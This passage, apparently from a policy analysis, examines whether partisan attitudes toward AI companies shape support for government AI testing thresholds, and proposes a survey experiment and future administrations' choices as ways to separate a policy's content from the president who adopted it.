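The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally favourably in 2024, and that Democrats have since become much more negative and Republicans more positive. If opinions about testing follow opinions about the companies, a future president could gain more than Trump did from abandoning a rival's framework.

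### Separating the threshold from the president who adopted it

The January 2025 survey offers weak evidence that a policy's origin matters. Republicans were as willing as Democrats to require approval from an unnamed government board, but 15 points less willing than Democrats to authorise the institute Biden's officials had created. Assuming about 400 respondents from each party, the sampling error on that gap would be roughly 7 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. A general dislike of government bodies would not explain it either, because the board would also be one. But many respondents were unsure about the institute, and some Republicans may not have known what it did.

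A pollster could settle this for voters with an experiment. Every Republican in the sample would read the same description of a threshold, but a random half would learn that Biden had adopted it. If support without his name is about 70%, detecting a 10-point drop with the usual 80% chance of success requires:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 330 people in each group

The sample of 750 Republicans in the May 2026 survey would have been large enough.

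Officials are harder to study because researchers cannot randomly assign their predecessors. The reviews Trump ordered in January 2025 would be the most direct evidence, since his advisers had to judge Biden's AI policies one at a time. Their notes might show whether they objected to the threshold, to the reporting requirement, or to any policy associated with Biden.

Future decisions will also help show why administrations change thresholds. Suppose a Democrat takes office in January 2029 and inherits Order 14409. Revoking it and issuing a near copy under new names would suggest that the objection was to the predecessor rather than the policy. Keeping the threshold but making the review compulsory would point to a disagreement about regulation, and replacing the secret cyber benchmark for stated technical reasons would point to one about measurement. If a Republican wins instead and abandons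 the order, hostility to the other party cannot be the reason.
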